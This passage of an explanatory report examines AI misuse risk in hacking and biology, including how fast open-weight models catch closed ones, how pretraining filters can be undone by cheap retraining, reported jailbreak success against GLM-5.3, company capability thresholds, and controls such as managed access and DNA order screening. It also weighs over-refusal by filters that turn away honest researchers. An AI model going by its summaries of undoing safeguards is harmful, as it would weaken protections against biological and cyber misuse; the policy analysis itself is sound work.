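Part of the difference comes from the subject, since open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. An overall score is therefore a poor guide to any particular danger. These studies include no comparable figure for biology, and AISI warns against applying its result to other subjects.

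The size of the gap also depends on which dates are compared. Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as the best open-weight model. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the gap was 64 days, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score at the start of September. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days, and it will keep growing daily until one does. For anyone relying on closed models to keep an ability under control, 64 days is the more relevant figure, because that is how long it took for the weights of an equally good model to become public. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out.

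Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use. That would exclude Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, and any models that companies use only internally. Open-weight models may therefore be much more than three months behind the best model in existence.

The two figures also come from different kinds of test. AISI's lower figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The higher figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI has fewer of these long tests and treats them as weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true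 gap may be slightly smaller.

*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results from 17 tests and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune their models for public tests, which may make some open-weight models look better than they are.

It is hard to tell whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. AISI measured it at six to ten months in 2025, so its July figure suggests that open-weight models were catching up. But the closed models in that comparison came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. AISI doesn't claim to know how soon open-weight models will match them.

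### What can defenders do in the meantime?

AISI points out that during the adaptation buffer, defenders who can use the best closed models have a chance to act before attackers can get similar abilities without the same safeguards.

Anthropic tried to use this window with its limited release of Mythos Preview in April. Its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks by itself. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that simple attempts to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

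Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting its caution as worthwhile. Barry's result also suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. If the gap of six to seven months is measured from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matches the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. The partners may therefore have had somewhat more time than the four months between the two releases.

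Finding vulnerabilities protects users only if the fixes reach them, and a published fix can help attackers until users install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser, but not yet delivered to users, to produce working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

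Suppose an open-weight model follows a closed one after five months. If defenders wait one month for access, take two months to find and repair the flaws, and need another month to get the updates to users, they finish with a month to spare. If the buffer shrinks to three months, the same process finishes a month too late. Defenders can gain as much from earlier access or faster delivery of updates as from a longer buffer.

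The buffer used to be longer for novices than for experts, because someone first had to turn the weights into a product. Hosting services and coding agents have greatly shortened that extra delay. The buffer also helps less in biology, where defences take longer to prepare.

### Can a model go without the dangerous knowledge?

Leaving harmful material out of the training data lowers *c* wherever the model runs. Developers of biological models have relied heavily on this method, and AISI says some have cited it to justify publishing the weights.

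The evidence on language models is fairly encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes several 6.9-billion-parameter models that researchers trained from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models had much less of that knowledge than unfiltered models but performed as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining meant to undo the protection, using about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards added after the main training had mostly failed within a few dozen steps.

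But these models could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool. A filter therefore protects best against a novice who doesn't know what to look for. An agent that can search for the missing material itself would weaken that protection.

The large improvement in resistance also looks smaller when measured by the cost of undoing it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter in the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost less than $100. This estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to retrain a model. For most novices, getting the data and learning to retrain the model would be the main obstacles.

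Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, ran the most thorough test on biological models so far. They trained the protein model ESM-2 at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The broadest filter removed only 4.8% of the training entries. In its summary, AISI calls the method "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable".

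The filter made the models worse at predicting features of viral proteins, but they did about as well as before on other proteins. It had a larger effect on larger models. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. The largest model did better than the smallest, but for viral proteins this improvement was only 36% as large with filtered data as without the filter. For other proteins it was 99% as large. The filter's effect also varied across virus families. One family accounted for more than three quarters of the largest filtered model's loss on one measure, and for some others the predictions of mutation effects barely changed.

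Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, using less than $80 of computing even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. However, they tested only one family of models and trained each version once. They also measured how well the models predict properties of proteins, which is very different from measuring whether anyone could use them to do harm.

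Righetti and colleagues used a coding agent to retrain Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans and other animals out of its training data. The retraining took a weekend and about $760. The model clearly improved on the viruses in its new training data, but on viruses outside that data the improvement was smaller and could have been due to chance. The experiment suggests that a coding agent can handle the technical difficulty of retraining, but it is weaker evidence that retraining restored the missing capability.

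If money and technical skill no longer keep people from undoing a filter, access to the data matters more. The protein models needed data from a family of viruses to do well on it, and learned little about it from other families. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging, because it means that withholding new data on the most dangerous viruses could work. Withholding can't work for data that is already public, which includes most of what their own models used. Other researchers are trying to make a model store dangerous knowledge in a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes before release. The developer could keep a complete version for users it trusts.

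### The case for publishing weights

Open weights have large benefits, and some of them depend on the same loss of control that creates the risk. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. AISI adds that a provider can't change or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so people can build on it without fear that it will stop working. Scientists can also examine a model's internals. AISI uses open weights for some of its own safety research.

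Competition is another argument for publishing weights. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand was so high. Publishing the weights lets other companies meet that demand and puts pressure on prices. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, though its index score was only slightly lower. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes very large savings once an open-weight model can handle a task. For biologists whose ordinary questions trigger the filters on hosted models, an open-weight model may also be the only convenient way to get an answer.

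Defenders of open weights also argue that critics should count only marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do. This is often a strong argument. The retrained version of Evo 2, for example, added little danger because other public models were already better at the relevant predictions. Withholding it would have deprived legitimate researchers of a useful tool and hardly slowed anyone else.

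However, the answer depends on what people can already get, and a hosted model with good safeguards gives a novice very little dangerous help. Suppose a hosted model has a 0.9 chance of being capable of some harmful task (*c*), but its safeguards let a novice get help only 1% of the time (*s* = 0.01). The product of *c* and *s* is 0.009. An open-weight model with a *c* of only 0.6 and no working safeguards has an *s* of 1, so its product is 0.6, about 67 times as high. An open-weight model can therefore add a great deal of risk even if it is well behind the frontier.

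If a hosted model of similar ability has weak safeguards, the open-weight model adds much less risk. FAR.AI's tests suggest that this is true for some kinds of misuse. But the hosted model's provider could strengthen its safeguards next month, and the open-weight release would then look much worse.

Measuring only marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase. If each of ten releases raises the danger 5% above its previous level, every developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little, yet the total danger has risen by 63%. One remedy is to compare a new model both with its latest rivals and with what people could do at some fixed earlier date. Even that comparison would probably favour publishing most open-weight models, because most are not the first to offer novices any serious kind of harmful help. The case for withholding weights is strongest when a model would be the first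 to offer such help.

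## Are novices the right people to guard against?

Controls that make a model harder to use protect mainly against unskilled people. They do little against a trained biologist, who can ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and set up difficult software. If most of the danger in biology comes from trained people, usability controls target the wrong group.

The evidence doesn't settle whether novices or trained people are more dangerous. Trained people are probably the greater concern for new kinds of weapon, and novices could become the greater concern for known ones if their chances of success improve greatly. People in between, such as those with a science degree but no specialist experience, may be a greater concern than either.

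### The case for worrying about novices

Novices far outnumber experts, so if the wish to kill large numbers of people is about as rare among biologists as among everyone else, nearly everyone who has it is a novice. Lack of skill has probably kept most of these people from doing serious harm, and a model that supplied the skill would weaken that barrier for all of them. Experts may also be less likely to try, since they have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice.

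The barrier may already be weaker than the laboratory trials suggest. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. It discusses a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, which shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult practical work. But growing a virus takes different skills, and the case is well known because the attacker succeeded, while people who tried something similar and gave up have mostly left no record.

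### The case for worrying about experts

Two of the best-known biological attackers were not novices. Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist had studied virology at graduate level, and US investigators concluded that a senior researcher at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

Aum complicates the argument for both sides, though. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point points out that even terrorists with real scientific knowledge and considerable money failed to build true weapons of mass destruction. A novice working alone would probably fail sooner. But their failure also means that trained people have gaps in their knowledge, and someone missing only one or two pieces needs much less help than someone missing all of them.

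Experts can also do more damage when they succeed, because they can improve on published work instead of just copying it.

Some critics of the novice trials also argue that experts should be able to use a new capability before novices can, because experts know what to ask a model and can judge its answers. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, experts may have had the same help for years. A company that waited for that result before tightening its safeguards would be acting late.

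This argument is more convincing for new weapons than for known ones. An expert who can already produce a known pathogen gains little from a model except time, whereas a novice still has to learn how to do it. Models have already helped novices a lot on written biology tasks. For a weapon nobody has made before, experts lack knowledge too, and they are much better able than novices to use whatever a model can add.

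### An example with invented numbers

The two sides are partly arguing about quantities. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

people × share who try × chance of success.

Suppose there are 10,000 experts and 10 million novices, and that one person in 100,000 in each group tries. Suppose an expert who tries has a 0.2 chance of success and a novice who tries has a 0.0001 chance. These numbers are invented.

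| Group | People | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Novices | 10 million | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Novices make a thousand times as many attempts but achieve half as many successes. Now suppose that AI improves somebody's chances:

- If novices become 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the total rises by 0.004.
- If experts become 1.5 times as likely to succeed, it rises by 0.01.
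- If novices become ten times as likely to succeed, it rises by 0.09.

The 1.4 is Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical laboratory task. In this example, an improvement of that size adds more danger through experts than through novices. But even if experts always succeeded, the total would rise by only 0.08, which is less than the effect of a tenfold improvement among novices. A much better model could therefore add more danger through novices.

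Different starting assumptions can reverse the result:

- **Starting odds.** If novices begin with a chance of 0.001 instead of 0.0001, a 1.4-fold improvement adds 0.04, four times what the experts' improvement adds.
- **Intent.** If experts are a tenth as likely to try as novices, their improvement adds only 0.001.
- **Severity.** If an expert's attack does 20 times as much harm as a novice's, the experts' improvement of 0.01 does more harm than the novices' improvement of 0.09.

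A novice's gain also grows with the number of steps. If an attack has three steps and a model makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to complete each one, the novice is about 2.7 times (1.4³) as likely to complete all three. That would add 0.017, more than the experts' improvement. The Active Site trial found no such effect but was too small to rule one out.

Dividing everyone into experts and novices also leaves out the people in between. Suppose a million people have some relevant training, are as likely to try as anyone else, and have a 0.01 chance of success per attempt. They would make ten attempts a year, with 0.1 expected successes, more than three times as many as the other two groups combined. These people know enough to follow a model's advice and still have a lot to learn from it.

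### Does anyone know the real numbers?

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research nonprofit GovAI, examines what companies' tests of AI models' biological capabilities imply about the risk of an attack. Answering this requires estimates of how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm they would do, which model tests can't provide.

For its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind estimated the harm that various attackers might do with the model's help. It drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It describes the estimates as "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data", but considers them good enough to help decide which scenarios to prioritise.

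Better records would not help much, because successful attacks are so rare. In the invented example, the total of 0.03 successes a year is about one every 33 years. Even 30 years of perfect records would not be enough to reliably distinguish that rate from one twice as high.

Companies have some evidence about who asks their models for help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that all five biology cases involved scientists.

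In one case, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for research that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic was worried partly because the work was meant for a military research institute. Anthropic does not know whether anyone intended to make a weapon, and such research can also help with vaccines.

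All five cases involve skilled people seeking help from AI with worrying research, but they don't show what share of would-be attackers are skilled. Anthropic chose them as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it had found, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026). A beginner's crude request, which a filter would refuse immediately, might never make such a list.

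Skilled users, such as scientists, are harder to stop because they can give believable reasons for questions that would look suspicious from a beginner. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* quotes Anthropic's view that sophisticated actors use biology's peaceful applications to maintain "plausible deniability". Checking who the user is and where they work may therefore be more useful than looking for dangerous words.

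The case for focusing on novices is stronger for hacking than for biology. Anthropic says elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, as Ortutay reports. One example is the beginner who breached 14 companies with coding agents.

### Whose abilities do the companies count?

The leading AI companies have had to take a position on this dispute. Each has a framework with capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger protection. The thresholds for biology specify whom the model would help:

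| Threshold | Who receives the help | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | "a well-resourced team" | Develop new weapons without recruiting a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, High | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Create known biological or chemical threats |
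| Google, critical level | "low to medium resourced actors" | Cause additional harm "at severe scale" |

Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google's from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's 2025 definition in full. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its upcoming Astra model.

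The "novice" actors in OpenAI's definition already have some relevant technical background. Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of a basic technical background. Both thresholds therefore describe the middle group more than complete beginners. Google's wording refers to resources but not skill, so it could cover both a biologist with little money and a moderately wealthy amateur.

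Anthropic's second threshold concerns a far more capable group, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading universities. To reach it, the model would have to replace a kind of specialist of which the world has perhaps only hundreds, and the resulting weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

None of these definitions specifies how many people the model has to help. According to the commentary on OpenAI's framework, it is unclear whether the High threshold means enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. In the invented example, where 100 novices try each year, the first would mean 0.01 successes a year and the second would mean 100. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is similarly vague.

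The companies also measure help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. All three comparisons count most of what AI has contributed, including help that a rival's model already offers. When Google decides whether to release a model, however, it may consider whether a rival's public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk.

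The choice of whom to guard against also affects how well a company protects its weights from theft. At its biological threshold, Google recommends a fairly modest level of security, the second of RAND's five levels with some additions, partly because the people likely to gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry have safeguards and security that can resist even well-resourced attackers, which would probably mean RAND's fourth level. But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard on its own.

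### The thresholds are about people, but the tests are mostly of models

Anthropic defined its threshold by what people could do with a model, so it is odd that it mostly tested what the model could do alone. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 lists ten kinds of biological test. One was an uplift trial, two had experts probe the model for dangerous abilities, and seven gave the model questions or tasks. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold then in force, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

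Google also relies mainly on what it calls early warning evaluations. It tries to give the model suitable scaffolds and enough computing time, so that the results reflect what somebody might later build with it. This measures capability well, but it doesn't show whether a person with few resources could build the same thing.

There are good practical reasons for testing the model. A company can repeat the tests for every new version, whereas a trial like Active Site's takes far too long for that. The tests also tend to overestimate the danger from novices, who usually get less out of a model than it can do alone. When a company is deciding whether to add safeguards, overestimating the danger is safer than underestimating it.

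But it is still a mistake, and it harms researchers who are refused help with ordinary work. Tests of the model also can't detect when a new product makes the same model much more useful to novices. OpenAI partly accounted for this when it classed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. NTI's *Risky Business* notes that the product stood out for its ability to work with users' own data and carry out tasks for them. OpenAI was concerned that it might both help novices make dangerous biological materials and make experts' work easier.

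### How companies classed the latest models

Anthropic's recent models have all fallen between its two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, though it has become less certain that they fall below the upper one. It treated Claude Mythos 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In the system card for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, it added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

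A model can greatly help a skilled, well-funded team without crossing the threshold meant for such teams, because that threshold requires it to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but replacing a leading specialist sounds considerably harder than assisting a team that already has experts.

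Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, received the same classification, which Anthropic said it held "with some uncertainty". Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic again judged that the model had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold.

In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. This gives some protection against both groups, because novices face Fable's safeguards and experts have to identify themselves to use Mythos.

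An executive quoted in Axios' *Exclusive: Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (July 2026) said that Google had not reached its threshold. The companies define their thresholds differently, so Google's models are not necessarily less capable than Anthropic's.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on an exercise in which skilled people used Mythos 5.2. They worked on a scenario about either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

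Yet no report in these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. It seems to have saved the teams a great deal of time without giving them a workable plan. The teams also had significant problems that came from the product and its tools, not necessarily the model. A better product might therefore help experts more too, even with the same model.

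Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have met that threshold. He also doubts that this kind of testing would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

A more rigorous trial could measure how much experts gain. Experts differ so much in experience that two small groups might not be comparable, so each expert could do two similar harmless tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. If the researchers also included people with only a first degree in biology, they could find out whether this middle group, between novices and experts, gains the most.

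## Where do controls prevent the most misuse?

Honest people ask AI models for most of what an attacker would ask for. A control therefore works best at the point where harmful use starts to look different from ordinary use. For sexual images, that point is often the request itself. In hacking, it usually comes when someone tries to enter a network without permission. In biology, a few requests are alarming in themselves, but most look like ordinary laboratory work until someone tries to obtain dangerous material.

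No study appears to have compared the main controls directly, so any ranking has to rely on separate evidence about each one and on an argument about whether a model can recognise misuse at all.

### Can a model recognise misuse?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model usually can't prevent misuse because it lacks the context. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary, and the harm is in the web page or file, which the model has no access to. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work better because they check the link.

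Most questions someone would ask while developing a biological weapon are about general biology, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user plans to do with them. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew that one because a model can't know whether the person shown has agreed. They still think refusing to make any nude images is a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

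In the short reply *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) accepts many points of the argument it answers but not the general rule. Some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and Cullen thinks blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful.

*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for limits on the model. It distinguishes alignment (getting a model to follow human intentions and values) from capability control (setting hard limits on what it may do). Alignment depends on context, which people exploit by presenting harmful requests as educational. A hard limit applies whatever reason the user gives. For example, the paper would forbid detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal in every context.

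Siddiqui and colleagues use "capability control" to mean more than lowering *c*. The term covers training data, changes to the model during training, and filters around the finished system, but a filter only lowers *s*. They distinguish removing an ability from suppressing it, and say that many existing methods only suppress it. Even training meant to remove knowledge may leave traces that can re-emerge, so they want developers to combine all three kinds of control.

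### Two requests

Suppose a user asks for a polite email telling a company's accounts department that an invoice is overdue and asking them to open the attached file. Small businesses send emails like this every day, and a hard limit on such requests would block all of those businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that the defence belongs elsewhere.

The company that runs the model can still detect misuse by looking at the whole account. An account that produces overdue invoices from 3,000 different suppliers is suspicious, even though one such invoice would be normal. Reviewing an account after hundreds of requests is easier than judging each request as it arrives, and the prospect of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of monitoring, and want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting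 misuse.

If a user asks for detailed instructions for making a human virus more lethal, the user's stated purpose hardly changes the danger, because the answer would be just as useful to anyone else who obtained it. Siddiqui and colleagues have the better argument here. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that the information is already on the internet is weaker now than it was in 2024. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices did far better on virology questions with a model than with the internet alone.

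A hard limit would also block the few scientists with a good reason to ask, such as vaccine researchers. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that drawback. A developer that doesn't could refuse the public but make an exception for people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

Most requests in a biology project are routine. Filtering them can turn away far more honest people for each dangerous person stopped than refusing plainly dangerous requests does. As a hypothetical example, suppose a million people a year ask a model ordinary laboratory questions, and ten of them plan harm. A filter that stops nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 2% of everyone else turns away about 20,000 honest people, or more than 2,000 for each dangerous person it stops. Suppose also that 500 people ask for plainly dangerous details, and five of them plan harm. Refusing all 500 turns away 99 honest people for each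 dangerous one.

Many of the honest people that a broad filter blocks would be novices, such as students, who may not know how to rephrase a question or find the answer elsewhere. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that hard limits, rather than alignment, cause most of the performance loss from safety training. Needless refusals, at least, do seem to come from the limits. A narrow limit avoids most of these problems, but it also leaves novices with most of the help that models give.

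### Five places to intervene

A control point is a place between a model's training and a harmful act where someone can intervene. The table compares five, using the four factors in the chain: capability (*c*), what the service allows (*s*), elicitation by the user (*e*) and execution (*x*).

| Control point | Lowers | Whom it stops | How it fails | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
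| Withholding a model or removing an ability | *s* if withheld, *c* if removed | Novices and experts alike | Another developer releases an equal model, or someone restores the ability | High, because nearly everyone loses the help |
| Identity checks and managed access | *s* | People who can't show who they are or why they need access | An approved user means harm, or someone steals an account | Delay, loss of privacy, and exclusion of people without the right papers |
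| Limits on agents' tools and actions | *e* and *x* | People who can't do the technical work themselves | The user switches to another agent | High for honest novices, who need the automation most |
| Limits on product features | *e*, sometimes *x* | Casual and impulsive users | Determined users find another product | Low if the feature has few good uses |
| Physical barriers, such as checks on DNA orders | *x* | Anyone who needs the material, whatever their skill | A seller doesn't check, or the person gets the material another way | Low for most people, who never order anything suspicious |

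Controls on product features can reduce misuse quickly with little effect on legitimate users. X's limits on Grok's public account reduced abuse there within days, and few people had a legitimate reason to undress strangers in photographs. But a feature with many good uses, such as an agent that writes and runs code, is much harder to restrict without hurting legitimate users.

The evidence for limiting agents is weaker. Barkan and colleagues found that software barriers meant to keep agents from using biological tools did not work. An agent's own developer can do more, since it can train the agent to refuse and monitor how people use it. Righetti and colleagues want these developers to test privately whether agents can use existing biological tools, alter them, or build harmful new ones. They write that companies don't appear to study this systematically. They also suggest that developers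 let only vetted users do the riskiest work of this kind.

If two independent controls each let through a tenth of attackers, only one in a hundred gets past both. But the filter, the identity check and the account ban aren't independent, because an attacker using a capable open-weight model avoids all three. DNA sellers' checks on orders aren't affected, because they don't depend on which model the buyer used.

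The example from the start of this chain had *c* at 0.9, *s* at 0.5, *e* at 0.4 and *x* at 0.05, which gave a 0.009 chance of success. Suppose one country pays for better safeguards on its hosted models, which cut *s* to 0.05, and another pays for physical barriers, which cut *x* to 0.005. Both have reduced the chance to 0.0009. Then a developer releases an open-weight model with a *c* of 0.8 and no working safeguards:

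- In the country with better safeguards, the chance rises to 0.8 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.016.
- In the country with physical barriers, it rises to 0.8 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.0016.

The numbers are invented, and cutting *x* tenfold may be much harder than cutting *s* tenfold. But the comparison shows why a control on execution may last longer than one on access to a model.

### Managed access: OpenAI's Daybreak

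Under managed access, a provider checks some users and gives them a stronger model, or the same model with fewer refusals. This is meant to avoid having to either refuse everyone or trust everyone. One of the most developed schemes is OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber.

OpenAI has three levels of access. Anyone with an ordinary account has the standard level, which OpenAI recommends for jobs such as reviewing and repairing code. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work that looks more suspicious, such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on a company's own systems and for research into new vulnerabilities. Here is what each level allows on three of the models:

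| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Usual safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Usual safeguards | Usual safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

GPT-6 Sol has the same *c* at every level, and approval only raises *s*. But OpenAI asks for more proof before it relaxes the safeguards on a more capable model, so Daybreak controls access more strictly when the model is more capable.

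A self-employed security tester who wants to examine a client's website can apply for Blue as an individual if they are at least 18 and live in a region where OpenAI offers it. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, they need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the right person is logging in. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must then prove their identity, which includes a government ID check.

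If OpenAI approves the application, the tester still has to switch Daybreak on, because it is off by default. Some safeguards remain even after that. The tester may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they can't resell the access or build it into a product for customers. They also can't apply for Red, because OpenAI currently takes applications only from organisations.

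The security key protects against someone who takes over an approved account. The identity check probably deters people who don't want their name attached to what they do. Neither does much to stop a qualified professional with a believable job who intends harm. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", though OpenAI expects them to reduce the risk in combination with its other safeguards.

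Managed access screens users by identity and purpose, which are only loosely related to skill. It stops most novices, since a beginner will struggle to describe a professional use, but it also stops experts who won't prove their identity. For biology this may be an advantage, since the five cases that Anthropic described all involved scientists. Some of them might have passed an identity check, but the company would have known who they were and where they worked. As with restricted biological tools, though, managed access does little if people can get the same help elsewhere.

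### Who pays for the checks?

Daybreak's requirements are harder on some users than others. A large company can have its administrators set up access for the whole security team, while an individual has to buy a key and keep a paid plan. Teenagers can't join, though many security professionals started young. If someone fails the identity check and isn't offered another attempt, OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or explain the checks. A person who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

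Mistakes by the provider add to this. OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts the fault had affected. It apologised and invited those users to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

Honest novices have the most trouble, because providers mostly accept evidence that someone is a professional. The owner of a small online shop has a good reason to ask whether a criminal could break into it, but may not have a security job. The standard level may be enough for them, since it still covers finding and fixing flaws in their own code. A similar scheme in biology might be harder for an amateur biologist or a student between courses.

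A provider can reduce these burdens by applying checks only to the few kinds of work that could do serious harm, so that most novices never encounter them. The burden grows quickly if the provider makes users apply for access to whole subjects.

### The case for physical barriers

Righetti and colleagues argue that coding agents make physical controls more important. An agent can get round safeguards that rely on coding being hard, but it can't make a supplier ship a parcel. They recommend mandatory checks on orders of synthetic DNA and oversight of cloud laboratories.

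They make a similar case for securing data, since getting it may be the main remaining obstacle to building a harmful tool. They want governments to develop a tiered system in which researchers need accreditation, and approval for a particular use, before they can see the most worrying new datasets, including data on variants of viruses from families likely to cause pandemics.

Restricting access to new biological data would lower *c* for tools that nobody has built yet, but there are strong reasons to share such data, since drug companies and research funders are investing in it and it could lead to better treatments. The best time to decide who may see a dataset is before its first release.

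Checks on DNA orders are more developed. Biologists often order custom DNA from companies that make and ship it. Companies that screen orders use software to compare each sequence with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They also check who the customer is. If something looks wrong, staff ask for an explanation and can refuse the order or report it.

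Screening orders for genetic material catches harmful use at a stage where it looks unusual. A question about growing cells could come from any biology student, but few people have a legitimate reason to order part of a dangerous virus, and those who do usually work somewhere that can confirm it. The Active Site trial did not test such screening, because its organisers supplied the materials.

AI could weaken the screening by redesigning a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a test of four screening programs that their makers had recently updated against such designs. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two also did better. These results are encouraging, but Horvitz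 also calls for other screening methods because AI design will keep improving.

### Who has to screen DNA orders?

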